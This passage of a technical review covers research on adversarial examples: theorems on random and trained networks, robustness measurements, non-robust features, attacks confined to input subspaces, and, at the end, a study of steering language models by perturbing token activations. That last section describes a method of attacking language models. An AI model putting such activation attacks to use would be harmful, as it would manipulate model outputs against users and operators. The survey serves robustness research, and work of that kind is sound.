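Sutton and colleagues then tried random perturbations on real networks. For each test image they could successfully attack, they drew 2,000 random perturbations, up to 5 or 10 times as long as the adversarial one, and recorded whether any caused an error. They split the first three datasets into two-class tasks, and the figures are medians over a selection of these tasks. The third column gives the length at which a flat boundary would produce one error in 2,000 draws on average, which is √n/3.29 times the adversarial distance.

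| Images | n | Flat boundary: one error in 2,000 draws | Images misclassified at 5 times | Images misclassified at 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 784 | 8.5 times | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 | 16 times | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 17 times | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 118 times | not given | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 118 times | not given | 1.4% |

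Random perturbations cause errors least often on the largest images, as the theorem predicts, although the datasets and networks also differ in other ways. But most of these networks are more sensitive to noise than they would be if their boundaries were flat. On CIFAR-10, random noise 10 times as large as the adversarial distance would cause almost no errors with a flat boundary, but the networks misclassified 41% of the images. One likely reason is that the attack overestimated the distance to the nearest error because it moved each image along a single gradient direction. If the true distance is 60% of the measured one, the noise was 17 times the true distance, which would cause errors even with a flat boundary. Curved boundaries could also increase the number of errors.

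Sutton and colleagues also give an example of a classifier that is accurate even though almost all inputs lie close to its boundary. Each class fills a ball of radius 1, and the centres of the two balls are only 0.1 apart, so in three dimensions the balls would overlap almost completely. At n = 10,000, nearly every point of a ball lies close to the plane through its centre perpendicular to the line between the centres. A flat boundary halfway between the centres is therefore only about 0.05 from almost all inputs, but it misclassifies fewer than 2 in a million. In the half-space formula, σ is about 1/√n here, so if the distance is held at 0.05 as n increases, c grows as √n and the error rate falls rapidly. If the error rate were held fixed, the distance would shrink.

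The boundary is hard to reach with random noise only if there is a gap of this kind. In a second example, the two classes are the halves of a single ball, separated by a flat boundary. The classifier is always right, but typical inputs lie within a few multiples of 1/√n of the boundary. Random noise of a fixed length has a component of about the same size toward the boundary, so the chance that noise changes the label does not go to zero as n grows.

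The choice of measure matters for noise too. The theorem fixes the ℓ2 length of the noise, so the noise on each pixel becomes fainter as n grows. If the noise on each pixel instead keeps the same standard deviation σ, the noise's component along w also has standard deviation σ, and the noise crosses a flat boundary at distance r with probability Φ(−r/σ), regardless of n.

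## 2019 to 2023: local linearity in neural networks

The distance from an input to a linear classifier's boundary is the clean score divided by the dual norm of the weights. For a neural network, the gradient of the score can replace the weights in this formula, but only if the gradient stays nearly constant all the way to the boundary. The success of the fast gradient sign method suggested that it does. In 2020 and 2021, three papers proved that networks with random weights have a boundary about as close to an input as the formula predicts.

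### Random weights

Most of the argument can be seen in the linear case. If an input x has n values of about 1 in size, its length is about √n. If the weights w are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/n, the score w·x has a standard deviation of about 1, and ‖w‖₂ is close to 1. The boundary is therefore typically at an ℓ2 distance of about 1 from the input. This is about 1/√n of the input's length, or 0.26% at n = 150,528.

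This is the equator argument with the roles of input and classifier reversed. In the concentration explanation, the classifier is fixed and a random input almost certainly lies near the equator. Here the input is fixed, and a random weight vector is almost certainly nearly at right angles to it. Because the randomness is in the weights, the argument holds for any distribution of inputs. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) contrasted their theorem with results like that of Shafahi and colleagues, in which the distribution of the inputs makes every classifier vulnerable. Their theorem applies even where a robust classifier exists, which they considered the more interesting case because people recognise images without being fooled.

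For a network with score f(x), one also has to show that the gradient changes little on the way to the boundary. If the gradient within a distance r of x never differs from ∇f(x) by more than q, the linear prediction is wrong by at most qr. Suppose the clean score is 1, the gradient has length 1 and q is 0.1. For a step of length 1.2 against the gradient, the linear prediction is −0.2 and the true score is between −0.32 and −0.08, so a single step changes the score's sign.

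Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, proved that such a step exists for networks with one hidden layer. With M hidden units, the score is

f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + a_Mψ(w_M·x)) / √M

Each weight vector wⱼ is random as in the linear case, each aⱼ is randomly +1 or −1, and ψ is the function that turns a unit's input into its output. The random signs make the terms largely cancel, so the score is about 1 in size. The gradient's length is also about 1.

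The curvature, the rate at which the gradient changes with distance, is much smaller. Each weight vector has a component of only about 1/√n in a direction fixed in advance, and the curvature depends on the squares of these components, so it is about 1/n in that direction. Even in the worst direction it is at most about 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors. The gradient therefore changes substantially only over distances of about √n, the length of the input, but the score changes sign after a distance of about 1.

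Rectified linear units (ReLUs) complicate the proof, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. But few units switch over such a short distance. At n = 10,000, a perturbation of length 1 turns the input by about 0.01 radians, which switches only about 0.3% of randomly weighted units. An attacker who knows the weights might find a perturbation that switches more units, so Bubeck and colleagues bounded the change in the gradient for every perturbation of that length at once. Their proof for ReLUs requires somewhat more hidden units than inputs, but not exponentially many.

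They also tested random networks with one to six hidden layers. As n and the number of hidden units grew, the average step needed to change the sign stayed about the same, although the inputs became longer. With one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and hidden units, they found a successful step for all 10,000 samples. That success rate is weaker evidence than the nearly constant step size, because the search allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, and at small n such a step can be longer than the input.

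Bubeck and colleagues called their theorems a theoretical confirmation of Goodfellow and colleagues' linear hypothesis. For ReLU networks, they noted that the same direction, a₁w₁ + … + a_Mw_M, is adversarial for different inputs. The gradient at any given input is the sum over only the active units, which are about half of the total. Moving along the full sum still changes the score about 70% as fast as moving along the gradient.

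Daniely and Schacham had proved the earliest of these results, for networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Their proof allows the gradient to change but shows that it never becomes small anywhere near the input, so an attacker who keeps following it will push the score past zero within a distance of about ‖x‖₂/√n, up to a logarithmic factor. Near-linearity makes a single step sufficient, but an error can be just as close when the gradient changes along the way.

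Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers, provided that no layer is exponentially wider than another. For any input, a single gradient step changes the sign with probability at least 1 − p, and its length relative to the input is at most

C √(log(1/p)/n)

The constant C grows exponentially with the number of layers. The theorem also can't hold at every depth, because if the number of layers grows as a high enough power of n, a random network's output is nearly the same for all inputs, and small perturbations can't change its sign. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) covers other choices of ψ and shows that the relative size of the perturbation still goes to zero as n and the width grow.

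These results concern networks at the start of training, and their "errors" are changes of sign in a function that hasn't learned anything. Daniely and Schacham also ran a small test on networks with two to eight layers, trained to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones. They rescaled the digits to length 28, so that ‖x‖₂/√n was 1, and found adversarial examples a few units away for most of the 1,000 digits they tried. The distances have the predicted order of magnitude, but a test at a single n can't show how they depend on n. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the near-linear behaviour they start with.

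### Training that passes over a robust network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, objected that trained networks are not random. They analysed how training affects a ReLU network with one hidden layer when the training inputs have length √n and are nearly at right angles to one another, like random points on a high-dimensional sphere.

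A robust network exists for such data. It has one hidden unit for each training example, with a threshold high enough that no other training example activates that unit. Changing the network's answer on a training example requires a perturbation whose length is at least a fixed fraction of √n.

Training doesn't find this network. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower the usual logistic loss by making its weights larger. Earlier theorems had shown that if this continues indefinitely with very small steps, the weights approach, up to an overall scale, a solution to the first-order conditions of a minimization problem. The problem is to find the smallest weights that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. For a linear classifier, solving this problem also puts the boundary as far from the data as possible. Vardi and colleagues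 proved that for their networks, every solution to the first-order conditions is easy to fool.

One of their examples shows why. It has n training inputs, and input i is √n in coordinate i and zero elsewhere. The first half belong to the positive class and the rest to the negative class. The table compares two networks that classify every input correctly, each with one hidden unit per input. The figures are for n = 10,000, so each input has length 100.

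| | Robust network | Network with smaller weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unit j's weight on coordinate j | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Unit j's constant term | −1 | 0 |
| Unit j's input on its own example | 1 | 1 |
| Unit j's input on any other example | −1 | 0 |
| ℓ2 perturbation that changes the answer | at least 50 | 2.83 |

In the second network, all the other units are exactly at their activation threshold for every example. If an attacker adds 0.04 to each of the last 5,000 coordinates of a positive example, 5,000 negative units switch on. Each unit lowers the score by 0.0004, so together they lower it by 2, from 1 to −1.

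The attack relies on many units responding to the perturbation, and their small effects add up, as they do in εmn. But the network is not linear around the example, because subtracting the same perturbation leaves all 5,000 units off and the score unchanged.

In the general theorem, the perturbation is proportional to the sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1. Adding or subtracting this one vector, depending on the example's label, fools the network on every training example. The vector depends only on the training data, so it also fools every other network of this type that training on that data could produce. This could explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Goodfellow and colleagues had attributed the transfer to the networks' shared resemblance to one linear classifier.

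With N training examples and classes of similar size, the perturbation's length is at most of order √(n/N), or 1/√N relative to the inputs' length of √n. The input dimension n doesn't appear in this ratio, but it matters indirectly because the proof requires the examples to be nearly at right angles, and only a high-dimensional space has room for many such examples. For random points on the sphere, the proof allows N to grow only about as fast as √n. At that limit, the perturbation is about n^(1/4) long, still much shorter than the inputs.

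To test whether the result holds for larger datasets, Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with n between 100 and 1,000 and up to n^1.5 examples. The same kind of perturbation, still much shorter than √n, changed the answer for at least 92% of the training examples. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were random, so the networks could only memorise them. Training also continued until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, which is much lower than is usual in practice.

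In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues proved a related result for inputs that form clusters. Training leads to networks that classify new inputs well but remain vulnerable to adversarial examples, although robust networks exist for the same data.

### Dimensions that the data leave unused

Real inputs may also have no component in some directions of the input space. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) studied this case in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. Each training step changes a hidden unit's weights by a combination of the training inputs. If these inputs all lie in a subspace, so does the change, and the part of the weights outside the subspace keeps its random initial value. Training can't correct this part because it has no effect on the data, but an attacker can use it by moving an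 input out of the subspace.

The size of the effect follows from the random-weight calculation. Suppose that u of the n dimensions are unused, half of the hidden units are active, and training has left the output weights aⱼ unchanged. The part of the gradient in the unused dimensions then has a length of about √(u/(2n)), so an attacker who perturbs only those dimensions can cancel a clean score s over a distance of about

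s √(2n/u)

For example, enlarging a CIFAR-10 photograph from 32 × 32 to 64 × 64 by copying pixels leaves three quarters of the dimensions unused, because the four copies of a pixel never differ. For a clean score of 5 and pixel values of about 1, the distance is 8.2, or 7.4% of the image's length. At 256 × 256, 63 of every 64 dimensions are unused, and the distance is 7.1, or 1.6% of the length. The absolute distance barely changes, but the perturbation becomes fainter as n grows, which agrees with what Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured on enlarged photographs.

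The calculation also suggests two remedies, which Melamed and colleagues analysed. Smaller initial weights have smaller components in the unused dimensions. A penalty on the squared weights shrinks those components at every training step, and fitting the data doesn't increase them again. Natural photographs don't lie exactly in a linear subspace, so the effect is likely to be weaker for them and harder to separate from the effect of directions in which they vary only slightly.

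### Robust networks with a nearly linear loss

If linearity made networks vulnerable, one would expect robust networks to be strongly curved. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, found the opposite pattern among adversarially trained networks. They measured local linearity by the largest error that a linear prediction of the loss J makes within the budget:

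γ(ε, x) = max |J(x + δ) − J(x) − δ·∇J(x)|, over all perturbations δ of size at most ε

If γ is zero, the loss is exactly linear within the budget. For every allowed perturbation,

|J(x + δ) − J(x)| ≤ |δ·∇J(x)| + γ(ε, x)

With an ℓ∞ budget, the first term on the right is at most ε‖∇J(x)‖₁. The bound therefore separates the effect of the slope from that of the curvature. An attacker can't raise the loss much if both are small, but if only the curvature is small, the loss can still rise steeply and almost linearly.

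Qin and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, varying the number of projected gradient descent steps used to produce the training attacks. They then tested each network with a much stronger attack.

| Attack steps in training | Typical γ | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10 | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| 2 | about 10 | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| 4 | about 0.1 | 87.7% | 45.9% |
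| 8 | about 0.1 | 87.2% | 46.0% |
| 16 | about 0.1 | 86.8% | 46.1% |

The networks trained against one- or two-step attacks had learned a strongly curved loss, which protected them only against the attack used in training. When the loss is strongly curved, the gradient at the image is a poor guide to where the loss is high, so a weak attack fails. Misclassified images remain nearby, however, and a stronger attack finds them. Researchers call this gradient obfuscation.

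The result does not quite reverse the linear explanation, for two reasons. Qin and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with one another, not with ordinary ones. They also measured the local linearity of the loss, which can be strongly curved even when the score is perfectly linear.

Logistic regression shows the difference. With a clean score of 5, the loss is 0.007 and almost flat. If the attacker can lower the score by 10.5, as in the earlier example with 150,528 inputs, the linear approximation predicts that the loss will rise by 0.07, but it actually rises by 5.5. So γ is about 5.4 even though the classifier's score is exactly linear. If the weights are smaller and the attacker can lower the score by only 0.27, γ is about 0.0003. In this case γ is small because the attacker can hardly change the score, which is also why the classifier is robust.

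Qin and colleagues proved a general version of this connection. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, then

|δ·∇J(x)| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p)

where e is the error of a quadratic approximation to the loss. When p is not too small and e is negligible, a small γ therefore forces the slope to be small as well.

They used the bound to design a training method that penalises γ and the slope directly. On ImageNet with ε = 4/255, the method reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training, and took about a fifth of the time. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, a network trained with a penalty on γ but not on the slope still reached 44.5% under the strongest attack. On ImageNet with ε = 16/255, the method did no better than adversarial training, and accuracy under attack was about 6% for both.

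A network can therefore be both nearly linear and fairly robust within a given perturbation budget. Near-linearity makes the distance formula accurate, but the distance itself depends on the size of the gradient relative to the clean score. Tanay and Griffin's counterexample showed the same for linear classifiers. In random networks, high dimension makes the gradient large relative to the score, so the distance is short. Adversarial training or a penalty on the size of the gradient can change this ratio.

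### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that neither explanation fully accounts for what happens in practice. They objected to the linear explanation because some adversarial examples violate a classifier's local linearity and less linear classifiers are not more robust. Against the concentration explanation, they pointed out that researchers had trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image datasets, so geometry can't make every classifier for those images vulnerable. This doesn't contradict the 2018 theorems, because they assume that inputs are spread out evenly enough, and real images may not be.

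Ilyas and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to patterns that help predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive even when an attacker changes each input to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

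The 99 weak coordinates in the example of Dobriban and colleagues are features of this kind. The two accounts are complementary here, because these features lead training to spread the weights over many inputs, and the linear sum then makes the classifier easy to fool.

To test whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, so that an ordinary network assigned it to some target class. They then relabelled the image as that class, so a picture that still looks like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". They trained a new network on these images and tested it on unmodified ones with the correct labels.

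| Training images | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed toward a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed toward the next class in the list and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row is more striking because every dog in the training set had the same wrong label. A network that learned from visible shapes would have repeated that mistake on the test images. The networks must have learned mostly from the perturbations, which therefore contain patterns that real members of the target class share. Ilyas and colleagues took this as evidence against Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that adversarial examples come from overfitting, since patterns that occur only by chance in the training images wouldn't help classify new ones.

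In a further experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used ordinary training and changed only the features in the training images. For each training image, they took another image at random and altered it to match the first image's activations in the last hidden layer of a reference network. They gave the altered image the first image's label. If the reference network was adversarially trained, the altered images should contain mainly robust features. The table shows accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test images, with attack size measured in the ℓ2 norm.

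| Training images | Training method | No attack | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Rebuilt with an adversarially trained network | Ordinary | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Rebuilt with an ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

All four networks have 3,072 inputs, and three had ordinary training. Among those three, accuracy at ε = 0.25 ranges from under 1% to 48%, depending on the training images. Neither input dimension nor ordinary training is therefore enough to determine how vulnerable a network becomes.

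Useful but fragile features don't require a high dimension either. Suppose an input has two independent values with averages 1 and 0.1 in one class, −1 and −0.1 in the other, and standard deviations 1 and 0.1. The values are equally informative, but the best classifier gives the second a weight ten times as large because its scale is ten times smaller. This classifier misclassifies 7.9% of inputs, and its boundary is an ℓ2 distance of 0.2 from each class average. A classifier that ignores the second value has a boundary five times farther away but misclassifies 15.9%.

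Using a normally distributed model of this type, Ilyas and colleagues traced vulnerability to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. The attacker's budget counts a change of 0.1 in either value equally, but the change in the second value affects the classifier's output much more. Adversarial training with a larger budget makes the classifier's sensitivity to the two values more equal. The boundary is tilted as in Tanay and Griffin's account, but here the tilt improves accuracy on new inputs.

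The account doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial perturbations from which a new network could not learn to classify real images. They also cite an estimate by Gabriel Goh that robust features account for a small part of the accuracy in the random-class experiment. Their experiments therefore show that non-robust features are one source of adversarial examples, but do not measure what share of adversarial examples come from that source or how the share changes with n.

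## 2023: attacks confined to part of the input space

Resizing an image changes n, but it also changes the data and the weights that a network learns from them. In 2023, Godfrey and colleagues kept the data and weights fixed and varied only the number of input values that the attacker could change. They also had a practical reason to do this, because designers need to know how much safer a system is when an attacker can tamper with only 50 of its 500 input values, for example, rather than all of them.

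They also used the experiment to examine the linear and concentration explanations, which they consider compatible and closely related. They argue that the fast gradient sign method changes a linear score in proportion to the sum of the sizes of its n weights. This sum grows with n if all the weights come from the same distribution, so the linear effect is, in a sense, also a curse of dimensionality.

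This argument assumes that the weights keep the same scale as n grows, but the usual random initialisation makes them smaller. Even with that assumption, the argument shows only that n matters in both explanations. The half-space calculation connects the two explanations more closely, because both give the same ℓ2 distance in that case.

The experiment doesn't depend on the assumption. Godfrey and colleagues trained each network once, so its weights were the same no matter how few inputs the attacker controlled.

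### Attacks on randomly chosen inputs

The team attacked three networks of increasing size.

| Images | n | Network | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | Small convolutional network | 98.95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | ResNet9 | 91.72% |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | ResNet50 | 72.84% |

For each image, they picked d of the n input values at random and ran projected gradient descent for 16 steps, changing only those values. They repeated this for 32 values of d and 32 budgets on the two smaller datasets, and for 8 of each on ImageNet, where they used 10,000 images. They measured success by the network's error rate on the perturbed images. This rate counts images the network already got wrong, so on ImageNet it starts at about 27% with no attack.

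Comparing budgets is fair only if the attack uses the whole budget. With some standard step sizes, the perturbation never reached the full budget, which would have made the attacker look weaker than it was. Godfrey and colleagues therefore chose larger steps. Each ℓ2 step was half the budget, and each ℓ∞ step was a fraction of it that depended slightly on d.

At a fixed budget, success fell as d decreased, but it fell sharply only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the inputs. The curves of success against ε had nearly the same shape for every d and differed only in how far they were stretched along the ε axis. Success therefore depended on d and ε almost entirely through the single quantity

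ε (d/n)^(1/q)

where q is the exponent of the dual norm. For an ℓ∞ budget q is 1, so the quantity is ε × d/n. For an ℓ2 budget q is 2, so it is ε√(d/n). The table shows how much larger the budget must be to keep the same success rate on ImageNet.

| Share of inputs controlled | d | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 150,528 | 1 × | 1 × |
| 10% | 15,053 | 10 × | 3.2 × |
| 1% | 1,505 | 100 × | 10 × |

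The two budget columns are consistent. Changing all 150,528 values by 0.001 gives a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.39. Changing a tenth of them by 0.01 gives a length of 1.23, 3.2 times as long.

The formula also explains why losing control of most input dimensions makes little difference to an attacker at first. Controlling a tenth of the dimensions is like having a tenth of the ℓ∞ budget, and if the full budget was much larger than necessary, a tenth of it is still enough to make the model misclassify most images.

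### Deriving the formula from a linear classifier

An attacker who controls only a set S of d input values can use only the weights in S. The distance formula for a linear classifier still holds, with the other weights left out:

distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w_S‖_q

Here w_S contains the weights in S, and ‖w_S‖_q is the q-th root of the sum of |wᵢ|^q over S. A random choice of d inputs includes each input with probability d/n, so the average of that sum is d/n times the sum over all n inputs. Taking the q-th root gives

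‖w_S‖_q ≈ (d/n)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q

The attack succeeds when the budget is at least as large as the distance, which is when

ε (d/n)^(1/q) ‖w‖_q ≥ |w·x + b|

The classifier and the images stay the same throughout, so ε(d/n)^(1/q) is the only part of this condition that varies with d and ε.

The approximation replaces the norm for one selection with a typical value, which works only if the weights are spread over many inputs. If a single weight is non-zero, the attacker controls its input with probability d/n, and otherwise the attack fails whatever the budget. The success curves would then level off at different heights for different d, and no stretching could make them coincide. If the weight vector instead points in a random direction, ‖w_S‖₁ for a tenth of the ImageNet inputs varies by only about 0.6% from one selection to the next. The close match between the measured curves therefore suggests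 that these networks' gradients are spread over many pixels, as Franceschi and colleagues had inferred for VGG-19.

With an ℓ2 budget, the attacker's subspace need not consist of individual pixel values. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the MNIST test with subspaces in random directions and got similar results. With an ℓ∞ budget, they note in the published version of their paper, the derivation requires a subspace made of individual input values.

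### When the formula carries over to networks

A theorem in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) had already shown, for ℓ2 budgets, how much a network's curvature can weaken a restricted attack. It starts from the margin, which is the network's score divided by the length of its gradient. For a linear score, the margin is the ℓ2 distance to the boundary, and an attacker confined to a subspace that contains a share α of the gradient's length has to move 1/α times as far.

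Suppose the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and the score initially falls at rate p in some direction. A step of length r in that direction then lowers the score by at least pr − Lr²/2. If r is at most p/L, this is at least half of the linear prediction pr, so curvature can at most double the length of the perturbation the attacker needs.

For a random subspace, α is close to √(d/n), which gives the same factor √(n/d) that Fawzi and colleagues proved in 2016. If the subspace has 1% of the dimensions of an ImageNet photograph, α is about 0.1, and the bound of Dohmatob and colleagues implies that α is at least 0.09 with a probability of about 99.9%.

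They tested their results on two-layer networks with simulated data and on a LeNet trained to tell MNIST 0s from 8s. The share of inputs on which the attack succeeded was always slightly above the theoretical minimum. As a larger example, they cite SimBA, a 2019 attack on ImageNet networks. It can succeed more than 98.6% of the time while changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen input values, or 1.1% of the total.

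An attacker who chooses the subspace well can do much better than the formula suggests, because gradients at different images often share directions. If ten directions contained half of the squared length of a typical gradient, an attacker limited to them would have α ≈ 0.71, whereas ten random directions out of 150,528 would give about 0.008. Dohmatob and colleagues found that one direction stood out strongly in the gradients of each network they tested. When they moved every input along that direction, the share of inputs that fooled the network rose quickly with the budget.

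*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (2018) describes attacks restricted to another effective subspace, the patterns that vary slowly across the image. Keeping a fraction r of the frequencies in each direction leaves a fraction r² of the dimensions. In a random subspace of that size, an ℓ2 perturbation would have to be 1/r times as long as an unrestricted one. The low-frequency perturbations were nearly as small as the best unrestricted ones, until r became so small that attacks began to fail. The number of dimensions therefore predicts how large a perturbation an attack needs only when the subspace has no special relation to the gradients.

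### The exception for ℓ1 budgets

An ℓ1 budget limits the sum of the sizes of all the changes. The dual norm is the size of the largest weight, and the best attack on a linear classifier uses the whole budget on the input value with that weight. Since q is infinite and 1/q is 0, the formula implies that d makes no difference.

This can't be quite right, because an attacker who controls a random tenth of the inputs has only a one-in-ten chance of controlling the one with the largest weight. Otherwise, the attacker has to use the largest weight among the inputs they do control. The derivation fails here because it averages a sum over many weights, and a maximum depends on only one.

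Godfrey and colleagues estimated the size of the effect by assuming normally distributed weights. The largest of 150,528 such weights is typically about 4.5 standard deviations in size, and the largest of 15,053 is about 4.0, so an attacker who can change a tenth of the ImageNet inputs would need a budget only about 13% larger than one who can change them all. On MNIST, an attacker who can change 78 of the 784 inputs would need about 29% more, and one who can change only 8 would need slightly more than double.

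The results, in the preprint's appendix, only partly fit this. On MNIST, the success curves for large d nearly coincided without any adjustment. Adjusting the curves by the estimate helped at the smallest d but overcorrected at somewhat larger d.

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the attack sometimes succeeded less often as the budget grew. That can't happen if the attack works properly, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does. Another version changed only the input value with the largest gradient at each step, which is the best step for a linear classifier. It did about as well at small budgets but poorly at large ones, and it failed on ImageNet. A likely reason is that 16 steps can change at most 16 input values, each by at most 1, so the total ℓ1 change can't exceed 16 even when the budget is larger. The ℓ1 experiments are therefore a weak test of the linear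 model.

### Predictions from earlier papers

Godfrey and colleagues also worked out what earlier papers implied about restricted attacks. They drew on the work described above, on *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* by Cubuk and colleagues (2017), and on DeepFool, a 2016 attack by Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard that moves an input toward the boundary of a linear approximation.

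| Source of the prediction | Budget | Success depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Goodfellow and colleagues | ℓ∞ | ε × d/n |
| Fawzi and colleagues, Dohmatob and colleagues, Cubuk and colleagues | ℓ2 | ε√(d/n) |
| Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, DeepFool | any ℓp | ε(d/n)^(1/q) |
| Shafahi and colleagues | any ℓp | ε × d^(1/2 − 1/min(2, p)) |

Most of these papers consider only the input dimension n, so the predictions about d are partly the work of Godfrey and colleagues. For example, they went several steps beyond its two sources to derive the general formula in the third row.

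All but the last row agree with the experiments. For ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets, the exponent in the last row is zero, so the prediction doesn't depend on d. An attacker who can change 1% of the inputs would then need no larger budget than one who can change all of them, but the experiments show that the budget must be 10 or 100 times as large. Godfrey and colleagues said only that this prediction doesn't obviously fit. Shafahi and colleagues had used a series of inequalities to prove that adversarial examples are common, and had not tried to estimate success rates.

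The mismatch comes mainly from putting d in place of n. In the cube theorem, n is the dimension of the whole input space and the attacker may change every coordinate, so a fixed ℓ2 distance is reasonable, as in the half-space calculation. The theorem does not cover an attacker who controls only some of the coordinates.

### Fewer inputs for the attacker or for the network

Godfrey and colleagues suggested that an attack restricted to d dimensions is effectively the same as an unrestricted attack on d-dimensional data. This would hold if a network with fewer inputs had weights and clean scores of the same size, but that generally isn't true. The table shows how the attack's effect relative to the clean score changes in each case when the budget is fixed, using the random initial weights that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues analysed.

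| Change | ℓ∞ budget | ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls a tenth of the inputs | Falls to 1/10 | Falls to 1/3.2 |
| The network has a tenth as many inputs | Falls to 1/3.2 | No change |

With a tenth as many inputs, the initial weights are about 3.2 times as large, which makes up for part of the loss. Restricting an attacker to part of the input space doesn't change the weights, so nothing offsets the loss.

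The experiment keeps the data, the weights and the clean scores fixed, and varying d changes only the norm of the weights that the attacker can use. Tanay and Griffin's objection that the clean score grows along with the attack's effect therefore doesn't apply. The results are good evidence that networks respond to these attacks much as a linear classifier would. They don't show that larger images are easier to attack, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues later studied by varying the resolution of the images themselves.

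The experiment also doesn't test the concentration explanation. In the earlier example, errors fill a half-space and the error rate is 1%. If the coordinates now have equal weights and the attacker controls a tenth of them, holding the others fixed leaves a slice with n/10 dimensions. If the fixed coordinates add nothing to the score, the median input's distance to the nearest error rises from 2.33σ to 2.33σ × √10, or about 7.4σ. Errors also make up a much smaller part of the slice than of the whole space, about one part in 10¹³. For a set that rare, the isoperimetric inequality gives the same maximum distance of 7.4σ.

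Concentration therefore leads to the same factor √(n/d) when the boundary is flat, so finding this factor can't show which explanation is correct. To test concentration, researchers would have to measure how common errors are within such slices and compare the distance to the nearest error with the isoperimetric limit. Godfrey and colleagues measured only how often attacks succeeded.

Dohmatob and colleagues have a theorem that applies a volume argument to a restricted attacker. Suppose that the inputs of one class evenly fill an n-dimensional ball of radius 1, and that the classifier assigns every point outside the ball to the other class. The attacker must add the same vector of length ε to every input. The inputs that keep their label lie where the ball overlaps its shifted copy, and this overlap is at most (1 − ε²/4)^(n/2) of the ball's volume. For ε = 0.1 and n = 10,000, fewer than 4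 in a million inputs keep their label, whatever the direction of the shift, compared with 92.5% in three dimensions.

A typical point in the ball is about 0.7/n from the surface, while a shift that works for nearly all points must be several times 1/√n long. The common vector is therefore longer than the shortest perturbation by a factor of order √n. The formula gives the same factor for an attacker with a single random direction. The volume argument also explains why the shortest perturbation is so short. A version of the theorem holds for bounded regions of any shape, but it guarantees only that some direction works. Both versions assume that the inputs fill the region evenly.

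### Attacks on the activations of language models

The number of dimensions under an attacker's control also matters outside image classification. Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, attacked models that generate text. Such a model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token by D numbers called activations. Fort changed the activations of the first a tokens of a random text, using gradients to make the model continue with a randomly chosen sequence of tokens. He measured t, the length of sequence at which half of the attacks succeeded, and found that

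t ≈ κ × f × a / c

Here f is the share of each token's activations that the attacker may change, c is the number of different texts on which one perturbation has to work, and κ is a constant that depends on the model. For Pythia-1.4B, a model with 1.4 billion parameters, 12 combinations of f, a and c fitted this formula. Since κ was about 128, an attacker could control about 128 tokens of output by changing the activations of a single token.

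| Model | Activations per token, D | Output tokens controlled, κ | D/κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 512 | 24 | 21 |
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 36 | 21 |
| Pythia-410M | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 2,560 | 105 | 24 |
| Phi-1 | 2,048 | 43 | 48 |
| Phi-1.5 | 2,048 | 78 | 26 |
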